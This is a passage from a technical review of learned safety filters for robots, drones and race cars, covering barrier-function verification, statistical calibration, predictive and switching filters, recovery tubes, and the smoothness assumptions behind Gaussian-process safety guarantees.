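Even on the small tasks, zero violations were observed but not proved. The search for counterexamples can miss one. The safety argument also assumes that the true next state always lies within the range the model predicts, and Luo and Ma approximated this range with the predictions of several separately trained networks. If all the networks are wrong in the same way, the range is wrong too. Gronauer and colleagues also rely on an ensemble, and they call its accuracy a very strong assumption because a learned model can be good only where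 it has data.

### A proof for every state

To prove the conditions everywhere, a computer has to check whole pieces of the state space at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, a technique called bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute upper and lower limits on h and its slope. Together with similar limits on the dynamics, these give a range for the quantity that must not be negative, which here combines h with its rate of change under the best available action.

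Suppose the range for one piece is −0.1 to 0.4. The condition might fail there, or the limits might be loose. The program cuts the piece in two and finds ranges of 0.05 to 0.4 and −0.02 to 0.2. It has proved the condition for every state in the first half, and it cuts the second half again. If the upper limit for a piece inside the region falls below zero, the program has found a real counterexample. Cutting the undecided pieces like this is called branch and bound.

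Vertovec and colleagues certified 100% of the state space on all six of their benchmarks. The quickest proof took 1.7 seconds and used 1,432 pieces, while the slowest took 36 minutes and used just over three million. An older type of solver took 635 seconds on the quickest case and timed out on two others. The program does most of its cutting where h or the condition is close to zero, so it can leave the rest of the space in large pieces.

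This takes far less computation than a uniform grid, but the work still grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving a piece in every direction produces 4 pieces with two variables and 4,096 with twelve. Bhave and Khound had this problem even with a simple vehicle described by four numbers relative to an obstacle. Bound propagation certified only 35% of boxes with side 0.1. It certified 99.6% of boxes with side 0.00125, but covering the same space takes about 41 million times as many of them. They therefore certified a random sample of boxes, and for the twelve-variable drone they checked individual states instead.

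A successful proof shows that from every state in the region, the modelled machine has an action that keeps it inside the region. This holds no matter how often the machine visits each state, but it depends on the model's equations.

### A statement about most states

Conformal calibration assumes that the learned region contains mistakes and shrinks it until few remain. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, do this with Lin and Bansal's sampling method. For chosen values of ε and β, the method computes a correction δ such that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states with h above δ are unsafe.

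Suppose h is the clearance in metres that a network predicts for a drone, and simulations show that some states with a predicted clearance of up to 0.12 m end in a crash. A correction δ of about 0.12 m would remove them from the safe region, along with many harmless states with equally low values. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts δ from h, which moves the edge of the region inward and leaves the slope of h unchanged. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses the same kind of calibration to decide when a machine should switch from its normal controller to a learned safe policy.

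Sampling is very attractive here because the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. For a pendulum or a drone, 6,905 runs without a failure support a bound of one in a thousand on the probability of failure, at 99.9% confidence. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) treats this as a warning that such bounds do not always match intuition about risk, since one would expect a model with more variables to have more ways of being wrong.

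*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold on average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn from guarantees that hold, with a stated confidence, for the region they actually obtained. Anyone approving a particular machine needs the second kind, because an average guarantee doesn't help if that machine's sample was unusually favorable.

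In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) handle many state variables by compressing camera-like images of the machine into a short list of numbers and training two barriers in that compressed space. The strict barrier encloses the states they are fairly sure are safe, and the lenient one encloses a larger set. They sample whole runs instead of single states, and the number of violations in those runs gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. States between the two barriers are doubtful, so they give the machine more training from starting points that lead to those states.

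With 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, this extra training narrowed the bounds on the violation rate from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a pole on a cart. Ordinary training for the same number of episodes gave upper bounds of 45% and 43%, respectively. The improvement is large, but a certificate that allows a violation in up to 18% of runs would be of little use for a real robot. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that runs in deployment resemble those in training. They call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety.

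### What fits into the last 0.1%

When a machine has many state variables, an unsafe fraction of one in a thousand can include a large part of its normal operation. Suppose engineers sample each of a drone's twelve variables uniformly from its permitted range. A block that covers the middle 56% of every range makes up only 0.56¹², or about 0.1%, of the total volume. Every state in that block could be unsafe, and it would still be true that at most 0.1% of states are unsafe. With two variables, a block that takes up the same share of the volume would cover only about 3% of each range.

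Random sampling can miss states where a barrier fails, as Bhave and Khound found with a drone. One of their barriers met the barrier condition at 99.97% of sampled states near the edge of its region, but at only 69.6% when they sampled just hovering drones. This version described the drone's rotation by its overall speed alone, and the barrier has a kink at zero speed, where the motors' torque no longer helps to meet the condition. A random sample almost never contains a drone with exactly zero rotation, so the first test did not reveal the problem. A second version, which used all three rotation rates, met the condition at 99.1% of hovering states.

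If a state fails the condition, no available action slows the fall in h enough, so the argument that the drone stays in the region does not hold there, although the drone may still avoid a crash. In simulation, the second version flew 576 times from rest without a collision when an additional check predicted the next moments of flight and braked if necessary. Without the check, five flights ended in a collision. Nobody has certified the check. The barrier was also cautious, and admitted only 47% of the fast starts from which braking would have avoided contact.

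The percentage of evenly sampled states that are safe does not show how often a machine will reach an unsafe one, because a policy can steer straight for states the sampling missed. A policy that learns to fly fast will follow the edge of its safe region whenever the quickest route runs there, as in three of the tasks designed by Luo and Ma. If an unsafe pocket lies on that route, the drone enters it on every flight. A steady wind, or a person who wants the drone to crash, can have the same effect. A proof over every state covers these cases as long as the model includes the disturbance.

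### Filters that rest on trials

Many learned filters come with neither a proof nor a calibrated bound. Their developers can report only whether the machine failed in their test runs. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence, because a machine that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of completing all ten.

*ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) presents a barrier for robots that do not know their surroundings in advance. A large network takes each new sensor map of nearby obstacles and sets the weights of a small network, which the filter can query 200 times a second. The small network computes a residual r, and the barrier is h = d − r, where d is the distance to the nearest observed obstacle. For the car approaching an obstacle, d would be the distance ahead and r the stopping distance v²/(2a). The design forces r to be non-negative, so the region can never include a state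 inside an observed obstacle. But if the network underestimates r, the region will still include states from which the robot cannot stop or turn in time.

The experiments used a ground robot with three state variables, moving at a constant 1 m/s. In ten runs among randomly placed obstacles, the robot reached its goal every time, while three planners without the barrier succeeded in 20%, 40% and 70% of their runs. A simpler version without the guaranteed non-negative r also succeeded in all ten, so the trials do not show that the guarantee made a difference. Sensor noise and model errors occasionally pushed h just below zero, which meant the robot had left its computed safe region, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented a collision.

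Derajić and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, using four laser distance sensors and a model with four state variables. They report that it avoided obstacles but give no success rate. They trained both barriers on solutions computed with grids, which took 1.2 hours for the three-variable model and 16.3 hours for the four-variable model. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), another Crazyflie flew with a network that learned the errors in its dynamics model, but a motion-capture system measured its position 120 times a second.

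A soft robot is harder to model than a drone because its whole body deforms. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) worked with a silicone limb that bends when heated metal coils contract. Their filter needs no equations of motion. It learns a score for each action in each state, which estimates how safe the future will be if the limb takes that action. The filter allows a proposed action if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the highest-scoring action. They prove that a threshold of 0 keeps the machine safe if the scores are perfect, but acknowledge that the guarantee is lost if the scores are imperfect.

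The limb had to stay within 30° of straight. Sue and colleagues trained the filter in a simulator they had fitted to data from the limb. The simulator's typical error was about 15°, half the 30° limit. On the real limb, they had to raise the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative. The limb then stayed within the limit in all the recorded runs of one scripted sequence of movements. The filter used four variables, two bending angles and their rates of change, but not the temperature of the coils, which drives the bending.

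For machines with more state variables, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of dynamics models, as Luo and Ma did, but they train the filter to avoid states where the model's predictions are highly uncertain, as well as failures. This training takes place entirely inside the learned model. They then collect real data with the filter active, which allows the next filter to be less restrictive.

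Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a pole on a cart with four variables and on a two-legged walker with seventeen. Over ten repetitions of each test, it reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with three other methods. On the cart, no repetition had more than one failure. For the walker, the set of states in which the model's predictions were certain grew much less, and the researchers name this slow expansion as a limitation. They do not bound the probability that the finished filter fails.

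Engineers can avoid the difficulty of many state variables by leaving some out, as in the four-variable model of the Crazyflie, but the resulting region can include unsafe states. A drone can brake only by tilting until its thrust points the right way, and a model without tilt treats this as instantaneous. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) shows that barriers that ignore the current direction of thrust certify as safe some states the drone cannot escape. In two simulated scenarios designed to test this problem, a simpler stopping barrier failed in 15–25% of episodes. With the improved barrier, a simulated drone with thirteen state variables completed every scenario, but the barrier's assumption about how fast the drone can turn its thrust has not been tested on hardware.

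## How does the learned region protect a machine in deployment?

A safety filter sits between the task policy, which proposes actions to do the machine's job, and the motors. The proposed actions can come from a neural network, a conventional planner or a human driver. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses a filter in motorsport that changes the driver's inputs as little as possible.

### What the machine needs on board

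Engineers must carry four things over from training: the region, the policy that makes it safe, an estimate of the machine's state, and a monitor that can overrule the task policy. For the car approaching an obstacle, the safety policy is full braking, so the deployed software must be able to command it at any moment.

The filter has to work with the estimated state, which may differ from the true one. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, but its position estimate is a tenth of a second old and its speed estimate is 1 m/s too low. The obstacle is then 2 m closer than the filter calculates, and the car needs about 2.4 m more to stop than the filter calculates. If the filter lets the car go to the edge of the region, the car will hit the obstacle. The designer therefore has to add a margin of at least 4.4 m.

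*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, calls for fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their error. Fresh data can be scarce even on an expensive robot. On the humanoid in *FAITH* (2026), the filter makes 50 decisions a second but receives only ten laser scans, so it uses each scan for five decisions. The robot recovered its balance after a light push and avoided the boxes around it, but nobody measured how sensor noise and delays affected its safety.

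The monitor should be independent of the task policy, because otherwise one fault could disable both. *Physical AI* describes a learned policy that proposes actions and a separate mechanism that authorises them. If that mechanism is also a neural network, developers need evidence of its calibration, data coverage and speed.

### Switching at the edge

The simplest filter lets the task policy act until the machine reaches the edge of the region, then switches to the fallback policy. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it never changes an action that would have been safe.

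The car is d = 40 m from the obstacle, moving at v = 20 m/s, and can brake at a = 8 m/s², so its stopping margin h = d − v²/(2a) is 15 m. If the task policy holds the speed constant, h shrinks by 20 m every second. The filter doesn't intervene for the first 0.75 s, then brakes fully, and the car stops just short of the obstacle.

A real car would have to switch earlier. A computer that checks the margin ten times a second may detect the edge up to 2 m late, and the car travels another 4 m during the 0.2 s its brakes take to respond. The designer would then set the switch at h = 6 m instead of zero.

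The designer also needs a rule for returning control to the task policy. Under full braking h stays constant, so after a second of braking the car has no more margin than it had at the switch. If the task policy regains control at once and accelerates, the filter must intervene again immediately, and the car jerks as control alternates between the two policies. Waiting until the car has stopped, or until the obstacle has moved away, avoids this.

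A sudden change of action can itself be a problem, for example when a robot hand is turning an object between its fingers. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) compares abrupt switching with a filter that steers the task policy's action more strongly as the hand nears the boundary.

### Adjusting every action

A control barrier function gives that kind of gradual correction. Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The margin then changes at the rate

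dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u

Putting this into the barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh, and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, d = 40 m and v = 20 m/s, the limit is 8 × (15/20 − 1) = −2 m/s². The car must therefore already brake at 2 m/s², although the switching filter would not yet intervene.

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the task policy proposes to hold the speed, the car brakes at 2 m/s². If it proposes to brake at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. A machine with several motors must solve a small optimisation problem to find the closest permitted action. *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that whenever the action enters the dynamics linearly, this problem is a standard quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

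The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. The table shows the braking the filter requires, in m/s², when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the task policy would hold that speed.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Switching at the edge | Barrier, α = 1/s | Barrier, α = 2/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 15 m | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | 0 | 4 | 0 |
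| 30 m | 5 m | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the model is exact, all three filters are equally safe. A small α slows the car but keeps it away from the edge, where an error in the distance or in the brakes would matter most. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) measured this effect for a battery-handling robot and found that relaxing α from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the hazard rate from 10.9% to 17.7%. The paper's explanation is that a filter making the smallest possible correction can leave the robot moving along the boundary, where it spends more time close to the hazard.

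Switching requires only the value of h, but applying the barrier condition also requires a model of the dynamics, so that the computer can calculate how each possible action would change h. If the car is already outside the region, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. At 24 m and 20 m/s, for example, the condition requires braking at 8.4 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s².

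### Checking a path before taking it

A predictive filter can start from a much smaller region, such as the set of states in which the car is standing still in front of the obstacle. Before each action, the computer predicts whether the car could take that action and then brake to reach this region. At 40 m from the obstacle, holding the speed for another tenth of a second brings the car to 38 m, from where it could stop with 13 m to spare, so the filter allows the action. At 26 m, the same action would leave 24 m, less than the 25 m the car needs to stop. The filter blocks the action and carries out the braking plan that passed the check one step earlier.

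The method is safe because every approved action comes with a complete stored plan for reaching the small region, which the machine can follow when the computer finds no new plan. *Physical AI* notes that this argument requires exact dynamics. When the dynamics are uncertain, designers tighten the constraints, and the guarantee holds only with some probability.

Racing engineers adopted this kind of check for finished controllers some years ago. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built a filter that could check actions proposed by any controller, to protect cars at the limit of their grip, where earlier methods had rarely been used. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of the several versions that now exist by the set of states in which each leaves the task policy's actions unchanged, which is a sensible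 measure of how much a filter interferes.

The result depends on which fallback the computer simulates. If it simulates only braking, it will reject states from which the car could still have swerved to safety. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several fallback policies in parallel. It discards any whose predicted path breaks a constraint, then uses the remaining one that leaves the task policy the widest choice of actions. The filter ran on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and on a drone among virtual moving obstacles.

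Knoedler and colleagues combine prediction with the barrier condition. They run the fallback policy in a physics simulator and use the worst moment of the simulated path as the barrier's value. Such simulators often can't provide the gradients that the barrier condition needs, so the researchers simulate a handful of actions and interpolate between the results. Because the interpolated answer may be slightly wrong, they blend it with the fallback's action, and the fallback's share grows to 100% at the edge of the region.

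If the fallback's share of the car's blended command is e^(−ξh), where h is the margin and ξ = 0.1 per metre, then the share is 22% at a margin of 15 m. A proposal to hold the speed then becomes braking at about 1.8 m/s², close to what the barrier condition required.

Knoedler and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm pushing a box that must not topple. In simulation, where the box's mass was uncertain, 92% of 50 trials were safe. On a real arm pushing a cereal box of known size and weight, each decision took 45 ms on average and 66 ms at most. They show two representative hardware trials but give no success rate for the hardware. In a simulated driving task, their method avoided the obstacle in 95 of 100 runs. A trained neural barrier avoided it in all 100, but only in the scene it was trained for.

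Most predictive filters check the predicted path only at separate instants, so the guarantee does not cover the time between them. At 20 m/s, a prediction with one point every tenth of a second has 2 m gaps, and the check could miss a lamp post that lies between two points.

### When no action passes the check

Each of these filters can run out of safe actions, for example when a person steps in front of the machine. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses for this case. The robot first brakes to a stop. If that fails, it backs up to the last state where it had a safe action, then searches again among more candidates, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The sequence assumes that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre for every state the robot will operate in.

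Stopping is a poor fallback for some machines. A walking robot can't stop halfway through a step, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. When FAITH's learned safe set is empty, its filter searches for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, so the robot still has an action to take.

Stopping can also keep a robot from completing its task. The battery-recycling study compared four fallbacks under otherwise equal conditions, and holding still reduced task success the most. A robot can have a low collision rate simply because it is stopped most of the time. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends that developers report how often a robot resorts to its fallback, along with how often it collides.

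### Does the filter cost performance?

A filter lowers performance whenever it blocks an action that would have been safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that training inside a filter need not also do lasting harm, as many researchers had suspected it would because the policy is never exposed to the consequences of its own actions.

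The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action if and only if that action could take the machine out of the viability kernel, the largest possible safe region. The filter makes any policy's behaviour safe, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe policy. It also leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. The best possible reward with the filter is therefore the same as the best safe reward without it. If training with the filter gets within ε of that reward, the trained policy combined with the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy.

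The other assumptions are that every training run starts inside the kernel, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The result concerns only the performance that training eventually reaches. It gives no guarantee about how long training takes or that a given algorithm will find the best policy.

Few real filters are perfect in this sense. The barrier filter with α = 1 makes the car brake at 40 m, although the car could safely hold its speed for another 0.75 s. A filter whose learned region covers only half of the kernel may block the best route, which may run through the other half. The theorem is best used to explain lost performance. If a filtered policy does worse than it should, the region is too small, the filter intervenes too early, or training is unfinished.

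Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated car, running each method five times on two tasks: driving to a goal between pillars, and circling as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action if the car then stopped safely. It had no violations during training. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. It had some violations, but fewer than two methods that trained without a filter. Both filtered policies ended with rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the simulating filter learned faster and did better than all the other methods, probably because the car spent less time hitting walls. These results fit the theorem, but both the predictions and the driving were simulated, and stopping is always safe for this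 car.

The theorem covers the policy and the filter as a pair, so it does not apply if the policy is deployed without the filter. During training, the reward depends on the action the car carries out. If the policy proposes accelerating into a wall and the filter brakes instead, the policy is not penalized and has no reason to stop proposing it. Without the filter, the same policy would crash. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise uses the same filter in training and deployment, and the policy learns tactics that seldom trigger it.

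Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, suggest that engineers could omit the filter after sufficient training when computing time is short. They trained a policy to make a simulated car drift, or slide through a bend with the rear tyres at the limit of their grip. The policy chooses how sharply the car should turn and estimates the friction of the road. A predictive filter then looks for the choice closest to the policy's that keeps the car within 1.5 m of its path over the next ten steps. The filter reduced the average distance from the path by 26% and the average heading error by 42%, but it had less and less to correct as training went on.

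Removing the filter in deployment would be risky. A filter that seldom intervenes in familiar bends may still be necessary in an unfamiliar one, and Zhou and colleagues found that tracking got worse on all three tracks the policy had not trained on. Even with the filter correcting the policy heavily in early training, the car drifted so far off its path that many episodes had to end early. This may be because the filter's model holds the car's speed and rotation constant over the whole prediction. Another possible reason is that the predicted path does not have to end in a region known to be safe, so the filter cannot ensure safety beyond the tenth step, where the prediction ends.

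### Guarding a policy that nobody can retrain

A company that buys a robot may get a task policy it can't retrain or even inspect. Chen and Nan studied this case in their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (2026). They froze the task policy and trained a separate neural network to estimate each proposed action's risk of collision and the danger building up before a collision. Its training data included random driving and deliberate attempts to collide, because a competent policy produces few examples of danger.

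When the estimated risk is low, the action goes ahead. When it is moderate, the filter looks for a similar action with less risk. When it is high and an obstacle is very near, a learned recovery policy takes over. Chen and Nan tested this arrangement on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Runs with a collision | 59% | 29% |
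| Large maze | Runs with a collision | 65% | 41% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | Runs with a collision | 70% | 0% |
| Arm lifting an object over a wall | Runs without a collision | 9 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

In the last task, the filter also raised the completion rate from 90% to 95%, because the unfiltered arm sometimes got stuck against the wall. The figures for the reaching task are harder to interpret because the filtered arm came within 13 mm of the obstacle on average, while the thesis sets the collision threshold at 20 mm. The 0% collision rate presumably counts only physical contact.

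The filter clearly helped, but the robot still collides in 41% of its runs through a maze, so it is not protected in the sense of a safe region. No proof or calibrated bound supports the network's risk estimates. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not help here either, because the task policy never trained with the filter. Each correction can put the robot in a position that the policy has rarely or never encountered, so the policy's next proposal may be poor.

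### Certifying only the way back

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, separate the two policies further by certifying only a recovery policy, not the deployed one. They do this because a race car or a fast drone performs best near its physical limits, where models are least reliable. Proving that an aggressive policy is safe requires an accurate model of sliding tyres, but proving that a cautious policy can take over requires a model only of the states through which that policy will bring the car back.

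Control engineers described this principle in the 1990s with an architecture called Simplex, in which a simple verified controller backs up a complex one. Berrueta and colleagues add a certificate that also specifies how quickly the machine recovers and how much disturbance it can tolerate while recovering.

#### The tube

A race car has no resting state to return to, so Berrueta and colleagues define recovery relative to a moving reference, the timed path that the recovery policy would follow by itself. They measure the car's distance from the reference with a weighted distance L that combines errors in position and speed. The tube consists of all states with L ≤ r, so it surrounds the reference and moves with it.

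Engineers have to verify three properties of the tube before deployment. Every state in it must satisfy the safety constraints, the recovery policy must never ask for more than the motors and brakes can deliver, and under the recovery policy L must shrink at a rate of at least γ. If the machine switches at time τ, anywhere in the tube, then

L(t) ≤ L(τ)e^(−γ(t − τ))

Wind and model errors push the machine outwards. If they increase L by at most D per second, the machine stays in the tube as long as D ≤ γr, and L eventually settles at or below D/γ. For example, if r is 1 and γ is 0.5 per second, the recovery policy reduces L by at least 0.5 per second at the edge of the tube. Disturbances that increase L by at most 0.2 per second cannot push the machine out, and it ends up within 0.4 of the reference.

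#### When to switch

The monitor predicts where the deployed policy will take the machine and finds when it would first leave the tube. Any switch up to that moment satisfies the safety condition. The computer chooses when to switch within this window based on the distance from the reference, how much the recovery policy would help, and how abruptly the controls would change. A poor choice makes the handover rougher but not unsafe.

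The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor also checks the measured state at every cycle. It works with the recovery energy V = L²/2, which must stay below r²/2. The deployed policy may continue for another s seconds if

V + s × (rate of change of V) + ½Ks² ≤ r²/2

where K bounds how fast that rate can itself change. With a limit of 0.5, a current V of 0.3, a rate of 0.5 per second and K = 1, the deployed policy can safely continue for about 0.3 s. Berrueta and colleagues write that the deployed policy has no modelling requirement, but this is a little too strong. Somebody has to supply K, and K depends on how violently the deployed policy can move the machine.

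A simulation compared the method with two barrier filters on a drone that had to fly quickly past an obstacle of uncertain size. The deployed policy assumed a radius of 0.30 m, although the true obstacle extended 0.66 to 0.80 m from its centre along each axis. The recovery policy assumed the full 0.80 m. In 20 trials with wind gusts, the drone always reached the goal with the new method, taking 5.2 s on average. With a barrier filter that blended the same two policies, it also succeeded every time but took 6.7 s and passed farther from the obstacle. In seven trials the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there kept it safe each time.

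A standard barrier filter crashed in all 20 trials, but this is weak evidence against barrier filters because Berrueta and colleagues had set it to avoid only the 0.30 m ball, which was smaller than every obstacle in the test. The comparison with the blending filter is fairer because both methods had the same information.

#### Eight recoveries in the rain

Berrueta and colleagues then tested the method on a full-size IndyNXT race car at the Putnam Park Road Course, where Xue and colleagues had also tested their controller. The car drove for 30 minutes in the rain at up to 20 m/s. Neither the deployed planner nor the recovery planner was a learned policy. The deployed planner followed an aggressive racing line designed for better grip than the wet track offered, and the recovery planner followed a conservative line.

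The tube for the car used only two numbers, the sideways distance e from the conservative line and the rate ė at which that distance changed:

0.5e² + 1.5ė² ≤ 1

The car could be up to 1.41 m off the line if it was not drifting further away, or drift at up to 0.82 m/s if it was exactly on the line. At 1 m off the line, the drift limit was 0.58 m/s.

The car switched to the recovery planner eight times. In the one recovery that Berrueta and colleagues describe in detail, the monitor forecast that a handover would no longer bring the car back into the tube after 1.68 s, and it scheduled the switch for 0.75 s ahead, leaving a margin of 0.93 s. The sideways error stayed below 0.5 m and then shrank. Over all eight recoveries, the median error, calculated as e in metres plus its rate of change ė in metres per second, fell from 0.38 just before the switch to 0.04 afterwards. Between recoveries,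 the deployed planner drove without interference.

The onboard computer could not evaluate the full theory fast enough, so it approximated several quantities. It used two error variables instead of the car's complete state, and a fixed weighting instead of one that could vary from state to state. A handover takes about half a second, and the computer estimated its effect with a first-order formula instead of simulating it. It also checked each five-second prediction at 200 points, smoothed the results, and acted on a forecast violation only if it appeared in successive predictions, which arrived about ten times a second. Berrueta and colleagues argue that these shortcuts affect only the quality of the switch and the available margin, provided that the theorem's conditions still hold. For the car, however, they don't give the recovery rate γ or a bound on the disturbances in the rain, so a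 reader can't check whether D ≤ γr was true on that track.

The trial shows that the monitor and the handover work on a real car at speed, but it tested the edge of the tube much less. An error of 0.38 corresponds to at most 22% of the limit in the formula above, however the error is split between distance and rate, so at least half of the recoveries began well inside the tube. Eight recoveries are also too few to estimate how often one would fail. The theory covers only a single switch in one direction. The car must have returned to the aggressive line at least seven times, and no certificate covered those returns. Berrueta and colleagues list a certified way of returning as future work.

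The car's tube was designed from a model rather than learned from driving data. In the drone test, a computer had verified the tubes cell by cell against the drone's equations of motion. In a separate two-variable example, an algorithm also used known equations to enlarge the tube step by step until it covered 83% of the viability kernel. Berrueta and colleagues propose to learn future tubes from logged recoveries, since each one shows whether the car could return from a particular state. The recoveries in the rain would be of limited use for this. To locate the edge, engineers need recoveries that begin close to it, and a cautious monitor prevents most of those.

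## Do the assumptions behind the guarantee hold in practice?

The guarantee of Berkenkamp and colleagues, like most that rest on a Gaussian process, is an argument with six premises:

1. The unknown part of the dynamics is smooth, and the engineers know how smooth.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's confidence bounds contain the truth for every state and action, at every stage of learning.
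3. The computer observes the full state.
4. The measurement noise stays within its stated limits.
5. The starting region is safe.
6. The software uses the constants in the theorem.

If all six premises are true, the machine stays inside its safe region with probability at least 1 − δ. But δ covers only the chance that the measurements are misleading, not the chance that a premise is false. A designer who sets δ to 1% can therefore claim a risk of at most 1% only if the machine satisfies all six premises.

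### Smooth, but how smooth?

Some machines violate the smoothness assumption. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, its speed changes almost instantly, and no useful Lipschitz constant describes the impact. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude discontinuous systems because a slight change in policy could make them behave drastically differently. A pendulum or a drone in free flight is smooth enough, but engineers still have to estimate its Lipschitz constant.

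The Lipschitz constant is one such number. The confidence bounds need another that is harder to obtain, a bound B on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of the model's error.

A Gaussian process relies on a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related. The most common kernel is a bell-shaped bump, and the functions with a finite norm are, roughly, weighted sums of these bumps. The squared norm is the sum, over all pairs of bumps (including each bump paired with itself), of the product of their two weights and their overlap.

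A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. The sum of a hundred such bumps, too far apart to overlap, has a norm of √100 = 10. Both functions have the same maximum and the same steepest slope, so an engineer cannot work out the norm from the largest possible model error and how fast it can change. The norm also depends on the chosen kernel width. With an unsuitable width, the same physical function can have a far larger norm or no finite norm.

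Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known formulas for the norm. One treats the norm as a kind of energy that increases when the function oscillates rapidly. Others give lower bounds that approach the norm as they use exact values of the function at more and more points. They found no way to combine any of these formulas with realistic engineering knowledge to get a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that algorithms whose safety depends on this upper bound cannot at present be shown to be safe in practice.

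Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of data generally gives only an underestimate of a function's RKHS norm. The smoothest function through the data has the smallest norm of any that fits, but the true function may have extra bumps between the measured points.

### What a wrong value does

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences in Bayesian optimisation, where a computer tunes a machine's settings by trying them out. A setting is unsafe if performance falls below a limit. SafeOpt, a widely used safe version from 2015, uses the same kind of confidence bound as Berkenkamp and colleagues, but for settings instead of states. In theory, its multiplier β must be at least B. Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4.

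They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10, so β should have been at least 10. With β fixed at 2, the true function fell outside the bounds at one or more points in 27% of the simulated data sets, and this rate varied widely between functions. A wrong bound makes a run unsafe only if the search reaches a point where the bound is wrong, so SafeOpt itself failed less often on average. The table shows the results of 10,000 runs on each function. When the software calculated β, δ was 1%.

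| Choice of β | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| Calculated with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| Calculated with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated with B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the share of unsafe runs on the worst function was 13 times the 1% that δ allows. The share across all hundred functions was 0.9%, but the theorem is supposed to hold for each function separately. An engineer with one machine needs the guarantee to hold for that machine.

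Too high a value is safe but can stop exploration. Suppose performance must stay above 0, the model predicts 1.0 at the starting setting, and its uncertainty there is 0.08. With β = 10, the lower bound is 0.2, which leaves some room to certify neighbouring settings. With β = 20, it is −0.6, so the computer can't certify anything new. Engineers also can't tell which values are cautious, because they can't judge whether the norm of a real machine is nearer 2 or 2,000.

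Even with a correct norm, the guarantee can fail if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel four times too wide, roughly a tenth of runs were unsafe. They report 12.57% over all functions and 9.43% for the worst one, which cannot both be right because the overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate. Engineers cannot tune these settings by trial and error on the real machine, because every trial has to be safe.

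### Doing without the norm

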